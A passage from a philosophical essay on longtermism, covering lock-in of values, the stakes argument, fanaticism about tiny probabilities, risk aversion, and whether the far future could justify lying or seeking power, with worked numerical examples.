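One commenter on the option value post thinks that preventing undesirable lock-ins is good whatever we expect from the future. The post's author replies that a bad lock-in might still prevent something worse. Even a good law that later people can repeal is less secure than one they can't. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a law on the treatment of animals is right. If later people can change it, they will correct a bad law half the time and spoil a good one 10 per cent of the time. The chance that they end up with a good law is then

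0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 per cent,

which is slightly better than fixing the law now. If they would spoil a good law 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 74 per cent, and fixing it would be better. So the case for leaving the question open depends on how well later people will judge, just as it did for extinction.

### Do we owe later generations power?

All these arguments value later people's power for its results. Some people would say that we also owe them that power. A reviewer in The Philosopher questions whether anyone can owe anything to "the future", since obligations are normally to people. But in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Precipice Quotes*, Ord writes that neglecting existential risk might wrong people, both those who will live later and those who lived before us and trusted us to continue their work.

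The idea that we owe later people power gives a weaker reason to prevent extinction than to prevent lock-in, in which today's rulers fix the law permanently. After extinction, there would be no later people to lack power or complain about it, but lock-in may leave billions of people living under laws they can't change.

We can test whether they would have a complaint even if the law did them no harm by comparing two imaginary colonies with the same excellent constitution. The residents of the first can amend it but never want to. In the second, machines installed by the founders prevent any amendment, but the residents would never have wanted one anyway. Life goes equally well in both colonies. The residents of the second are in the same position as Ben with his rusted gate, except that other people deliberately took away their option.

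The residents of the second colony could object that the founders chose the laws everyone lives under and left nobody else a choice. Like the complaint of someone denied a vote, this objection doesn't depend on power being good in itself. To find out whether the residents had also lost something good in itself, we would have to suppose that an accident had taken away their choice, as with Ann's telephone line.

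If power is good in itself, survival may be worth more than the earlier figures suggest. Suppose that people control their common future only in the good futures, and that this control adds a value of *v* there. Survival is then worth

0.4 × (100 + v) − 60,

which is positive only if *v* is more than 50. The pessimist would have to think that having control is worth at least half as much as everything else in a good future put together. It would also matter whether creating more people who have something good makes the world better. Mogensen discusses the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding lives that are not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding lives that are worth living doesn't make it better. Someone who holds this view could think that power is good for whoever exists and still see no reason to create more people so that they can have it.

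### Someone who is sure of her values

Mogensen notes that people who are uncertain about morality may find it worth giving something up to get evidence about which moral theory is true, but someone already certain of a theory would not.

The example of the law about animals shows that the case for openness weakens quickly as we become more confident that the law is good. If we are 80 per cent confident, leaving the law open is better only if later people are more than four times as likely to correct a bad law as to spoil a good one. At 99 per cent, they must be more than 99 times as likely. At 100 per cent, leaving the law open has no possible benefit, because later people could spoil it but not correct it.

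The obvious reply is that she shouldn't be so certain. Wiblin and Harris give the example of Kant, who was an early advocate of democracy and international cooperation but also believed that women had no place in civil society and that some races ranked above others. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that we are making moral errors too. That gives us good reason to doubt any complete set of values, but less reason to doubt that slavery is wrong.

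Someone who remains certain of her values might still have a reason to leave the question of which values are right open if other people are just as certain of different ones. Suppose ten groups hold rival values, exactly one set of which is right, and each group is equally likely to lock in its own for ever. The right values then have only a 10 per cent chance of being locked in, however sure each group is. If she thinks later people would reach her view more than 10 per cent of the time, she should prefer an agreement that nobody will lock anything in. The other nine groups may well reason the same way about their own views.

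That reason disappears if she is sure to win. She could then have a reason to leave the question open only if later people's power matters apart from what they do with it, either because she owes it to them or because it is good in itself. She might accept this if the question is how they will run their own lives, as a father may let his daughter choose a career even when he is sure which would suit her best. It would be much harder to accept if the question were whether some of them may enslave the rest, since leaving that open would give the enslavers power while taking away nearly all of their victims' power.

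## Can the size of a possible impact override other moral considerations?

Longtermists hold that effects on the far future matter greatly, or matter most, in deciding what to do now, mainly because far more people may live in the future than are alive today. If they are right, a slight chance of influencing the far future could be worth more than definitely saving lives now, and people might have a duty to seek that influence ahead of almost anything else.

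Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend two claims about the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money on doing good or which career to choose. The first, about value, is that the options with the best expected results overall are also close to the best for the far future, and do much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. The second is that people ought to choose one of those options. This doesn't follow from the first claim, since a woman might do the most good by giving away her house without having any duty to do so.

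The claim about value rests on large numbers. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000. On one of their lower estimates, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 1 million lives

on average. To get from value to duty, they use an argument about stakes:

- When the stakes are very high, no serious constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
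- The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.
- So in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore (2021) defines a constraint as forbidding a kind of act even when doing it would prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. People also have prerogatives, which are permissions to put their own lives and projects ahead of the greater good. Greaves and MacAskill point out that prerogatives shrink in emergencies. In wartime, for example, people may have to leave their families and risk their lives.

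Charlotte Unruh rejects the first premise in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. She thinks people must help others often enough, but have no general duty to do whatever is best. Chappell's reply, *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, uses the example of a button that sends a robot lifeguard to a drowning person. It would be indecent to refuse to press it on the grounds that one's chosen cause is music. If a second button supported the arts and only one of the two would work, some people might think it permissible to press either, but surely not if the first would prevent a genocide. This is a good reason to think that stakes affect what we ought to do. But Chappell's button is certain to work, so the example doesn't show how to treat a tiny chance of preventing something much worse.

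It is also unclear which sacrifices are minor. In *Longtermism and its Limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Jordan Walters notes that funerals in the United States bring in more than $39 billion a year, money that could go towards preventing catastrophes. Walters imagines a pill that would end people's attachment to the dead and free them to care about the future, and thinks most of us would refuse it. The argument about stakes is stronger when it concerns money that someone has already decided to give away. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism.

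### Ten children and a billion years

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, compares two ways of donating the same sum. A charity that distributes bednets has a 90 per cent chance of saving ten children, who would each live for another 70 years, and a 10 per cent chance of achieving nothing. On average it adds

0.9 × 10 × 70 = 630 life-years.

The other charity lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10¹⁵. If humanity survives for a billion years with a population of about 10 billion, the future will contain at least 9 × 10¹⁸ life-years, so this donation adds

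10⁻¹⁵ × 9 × 10¹⁸ = 9,000 life-years.

A donor who goes by averages should choose the second charity, although her gift is almost certain to make no difference.

The comparison looks very different when we consider what each person gains. The first donation gives each child 63 more years on average. Someone in the far future who would live for 80 years gains at most 80 × 10⁻¹⁵ years from the second, or about two and a half millionths of a second. *Longtermism and aggregation* argues that if we doubt that many small claims can together outweigh a large one, future people's claims to help are extremely weak. Curran concludes in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, which asks how we could justify our actions to each individual.

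Greaves and MacAskill answer that tiny benefits to many people can create duties. For example, one more British soldier in the Second World War hardly improved any one person's prospects, yet he may have had a duty to fight. They concede that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. That concession matters more for a doctor with ten patients in front of her than for a donor who will never learn which children her bednets protected.

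### A chance of one in a trillion

Many people's first reaction to Pettigrew's figures is that a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵ is too small to take seriously. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. In their example, one option saves a thousand lives for certain and the other has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The second saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but choosing it will almost certainly save no one and leave the thousand to die. Philosophers call the view that favours such gambles fanaticism.

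*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that it is hard to stop the size of a possible impact from outweighing its improbability. Suppose a thousand lives will be saved for certain, and someone offers to multiply that number by a million in return for cutting the chance of success by one per cent of its current level. That seems a good trade, and so does the same trade again. After about 2,750 trades, the chance of success is one in a trillion. Anyone who prefers the original certainty to this final gamble must either deny that "better than" is transitive or refuse a trade at some point, however much larger the prize becomes and however little the chance falls. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that allow such a refusal timid, and theories that accept the final gamble reckless.

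Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that refusing such gambles can also make our decisions depend on things we can't affect, such as how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Suppose we avoid fanaticism by capping the total value of everything that ever happens at 500. We can add 1 for certain, or take a 1 per cent chance of adding 1,000. If the rest of history has no value, the gamble is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5, so we should take it. If the rest of history is worth 450, the gamble can add only 50, so it is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and we should refuse it.

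In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) finds that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. The paper's positive case for even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious premises. But fanaticism is itself hard to believe, so these arguments show that every view about tiny chances has an unattractive consequence, and we have to decide which is the least bad.

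Greaves and MacAskill's more practical reply is that the chances may not be so tiny. They think $1 billion of well-targeted spending could reasonably be given at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. People wear seat belts to avoid smaller risks. But a $10,000 donation's proportional share of that chance would be only 1 in 10 billion. So a government could accept their argument without being fanatical, but it is less clear that an individual donor could.

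### When caution favours extinction

Pettigrew's own objection is based on aversion to risk in how good the world turns out to be. This differs from aversion to risk in one's own impact, which conflicts with benevolence. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets cautious people give extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. For the degree of caution he considers, the chance *p* of doing at least as well as a given outcome counts as *p*^1.5. A birdwatcher this cautious would value an even chance of seeing either 100 new species or none about as highly as certainly seeing 35.

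Pettigrew imagines four futures and measures their value in years of very happy life:

| Future | Value | Chance if we do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million |
| Middling | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest |
| Early extinction | 10⁶ | 1 in a thousand |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the long happy future by 3 in 10 billion. It also raises the chance of the long miserable one by 1 in 10 billion, because people who try to secure a long and happy future may succeed only in making it long. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity, makes extinction more likely and lowers the chance of each of the other futures by 2 in 10 billion. Compared with doing nothing, the donations are worth:

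| Donation | By ordinary averages | For a cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Future Fund | +2 billion | −1.5 billion |
| Quiet End Foundation | −2,000 | +3 billion |

Caution therefore reverses the ranking. Because the long happy future is so unlikely to begin with, the cautious person treats a small increase in its chance as only about 0.0015 times as large as it is, but treats an increase in the chance of the miserable future as 1.5 times as large as it is.

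Pettigrew goes further, arguing that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously here. Suppose a climber is leading seven others up a mountain and can't consult them. If she knows that three of the eight would rather turn back than risk serious injury, he thinks she should turn back. He can't find the flaw in his argument but hopes there is one. He concludes that its similarity to the longtermists' argument casts doubt on theirs.

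The weakest part of his argument may be his guess that a long happy future has only a one in a million chance. If it had more than a 36 per cent chance, and the middling futures were correspondingly less likely, even his cautious person would prefer the Happy Future Fund. Another reply is that the happy future contains goods he has left out, such as art and science. But with his original probabilities, the Happy Future Fund would come first only if those goods made the happy future about 600 times as good as the miserable one is bad.

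Pettigrew also considers whether the mere existence of intelligent beings might add value to every long future, including the miserable one. He thinks we value such beings for what they might do, and that this potential adds nothing to a future in which they never fulfil it. Someone who thinks power is good in itself might disagree. But he suggests that most people in the miserable future might be slaves of a small oligarchy, so they would have very little power to add to that future's value.

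### A dangerous century makes safety worth less

Many longtermists think that humanity is in great danger this century, and that this makes reducing the danger especially valuable. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that high risk usually makes it *less* valuable. Suppose each century of human life is worth *v* and humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct in every century. The future is then worth

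v(1 − r)/r.

The expected value of the future is only four centuries' worth if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but almost a thousand centuries' worth if it is 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, whatever the risk is. Halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent removes ten times as much risk as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent, but protects a future about a tenth as long.

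This greatly changes Pettigrew's comparison. A century with 10 billion people contains 10¹² life-years. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, lowering it by 1 in 10¹⁵ in this century alone adds

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹² / 0.2 = 0.005 life-years,

or less than two days, instead of 9,000 years. The donation beats 630 life-years only if the risk is below about 1 in 630,000 a century.

Thorstad considers several ways to defend the larger figure. If later centuries are better than ours, safety is worth more, but perhaps not enough to support that figure. Even if value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5 times as much as the present century. The best defence is the idea that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Suppose it falls from 20 per cent a century to 1 in 10,000. Cutting this century's risk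 by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries like ours if the perils last for two centuries, but about three if they last for twenty. Thorstad thinks the evidence for a short time of perils is poor.

A donor doesn't need to be confident that the perils will be short, though. If humanity has a 10 per cent chance of lasting a billion years once it survives the present danger, Pettigrew's 9,000 life-years fall to about 900, which is still more than 630. The break-even chance is 7 per cent. A larger possible future would lower it, but the donor would then be relying on one small chance multiplied by another.

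Thorstad's model also assumes that surviving is good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions this because forecasts are unreliable even over decades. It argues that if we have no idea whether the far future will be good or bad, we should treat equally large amounts of good and bad as equally likely, which makes the far future's expected value zero. Preventing extinction would then be valuable only for saving the people who would otherwise be killed, and some health charities would do more good per dollar. But this argument requires an exact balance. On Pettigrew's figures, if a good future is 54 per cent likely and an equally bad one 46 per cent, the expected gain is 0.08 × 9,000 = 720 life-years, and preventing extinction is again the better option. The answer therefore depends on a small difference in probability that few people could defend with much confidence.

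### Lying for the sake of the far future

Suppose the director of a charity could raise more money to prevent extinction by lying to donors. Many people think lying is permissible when enough is at stake. Suppose saving a thousand lives is enough. If the extra money would cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, for an expected benefit of a million lives, the director seems free to lie. For someone who accepts these estimates, a rule against lying that has any ordinary threshold gives donors almost no protection.

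The argument about stakes doesn't recommend the lie, because its first premise applies only when no serious constraint rules out the action. Greaves and MacAskill also deny that their view could justify atrocities, using the example of the guillotine in the French Revolution. They say that serious constraints are more plausibly absolute, or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. The appeal to alternatives is weak when the stakes are so large. If lying were even 1 per cent more effective than honesty at saving a million lives, the difference would be 10,000 lives. Their position therefore depends on constraints that hold almost regardless of the stakes.

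An absolute constraint must be fairly narrow. Even a drive to the shops slightly changes who meets whom, and over the centuries it will probably lead to deaths that would not otherwise have occurred. If we must never cause harm, however indirectly, almost everything we do may be wrong. Unruh (2023), in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*, responds to an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill about such indirect effects. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* points out that, by the same reasoning, almost any act that made a long human future more likely would also be wrong. A rule against deceiving people, or against deliberately harming them to get something done, avoids this problem. Driving to the shops doesn't break that rule, but the director who lies to donors clearly does.

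A constraint could also allow exceptions for a nearly certain disaster but not for a tiny chance of a larger one. Someone could then lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, but the director still couldn't lie to donors. This constraint would be timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but timidity seems easier to accept in a rule about how to treat other people than in a theory of how good outcomes are.

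### Trusting oneself with influence

People who seek influence for the greater good may also misjudge how they would use it. Suppose a woman wants a senior government post because of what she could do for the far future. She would improve the future by an amount *S* with probability *q*, and otherwise damage it by the same amount. Her expected effect is

(2q − 1) × S.

If she thinks *q* is 60 per cent, she expects an improvement of 0.2*S*. If *q* is really 45 per cent, she does 0.1*S* of damage on average. Larger stakes increase the harm from her error but don't improve her judgement.

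She has several reasons to overestimate *q*. She may want the post anyway, and the results will come too late for her to correct her estimate. The people who come forward are also likely to be those who think best of themselves. If 20 well-meaning people could each take some harmful step, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them will take it. Pettigrew gives the example of virologists who make viruses more dangerous to prepare vaccines, at the risk that the viruses escape from the laboratory. *Against longtermism* objects that people could use longtermist reasoning to cut off funding for any charitable cause by adjusting the numbers.

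A longtermist can fairly reply that these are reasons to estimate *q* more carefully, and that someone who turns down the post may leave it to a worse candidate. But a person who underestimates her own bias will probably correct too little for it, so she has reason to accept outside checks that she can't overrule. She also has reason to follow the rule against deception even when her calculation supports breaking it, because calculations that support deceiving people to gain influence are the kind she is likely to get wrong.

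### If power itself were at stake

The argument about stakes gives power no weight of its own. It supports seeking influence only where that would improve the expected outcome, and giving influence away where someone else would do better with it. None of these philosophers asks what would follow if power were also one of the goods at stake. The answer depends on how the value of power grows, though this is an extrapolation from their premises.

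Suppose that control over one person's life is worth only a billionth as much as a good life, but that this value grows in proportion to the number of lives controlled, without limit. In one scenario Greaves and MacAskill consider, a settled Milky Way has 10³⁶ future lives. A founder who could control all of them would have power worth 10²⁷ good lives, which would outweigh the welfare of everyone alive today even if she never used that power. Even a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of getting it would be worth a trillion good lives, more than a hundred times the present population.

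Her power would still be worth only a billionth as much as the welfare of the people in her galaxy. To outweigh their welfare too, the value of her power would have to grow faster than the number of people, for example with the square of that number. It would then be better for her to rule 10³⁶ miserable people than for them to flourish without a ruler. The loss to the people under her control might offset some of this value, but only if that loss also grew as fast as her gain.

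None of this follows if the value of a person's power has a limit. If no amount of power can be worth more to its holder than 80 years of good life, then a donor who could save Pettigrew's ten children, and with them an expected 630 life-years, should not let them die to gain control of a galaxy she would never use. The value of power could still determine which of two otherwise nearly equal options is better, as it might when Ada considers paying for her gate. Hurka's limit on how much reach can add to the value of knowledge makes a similar limit on the value of power plausible.

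A ceiling on each person's power concerns only how much power she has herself, so it needn't make our choices depend on ancient Egypt, as a ceiling on the total value of history did. It does require some timidity, since a person near her limit would refuse to risk a little of her power for a chance of vastly more. In a theory of welfare, someone who refuses that kind of gamble seems to neglect all the extra people she might have helped. Refusing is less troubling here, because she gives up only a chance of more power for herself.

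The limit applies to each person separately, so the power of many people could still add up to a great deal. If control over their own lives made everyone's life 10 per cent better, preventing extinction would be worth 9,900 life-years on Pettigrew's figures instead of 9,000.

Even on the unlimited view, if a rival would use the power equally well, the founder would have no more reason than Jacinta had, from an impartial standpoint, to want it for herself.
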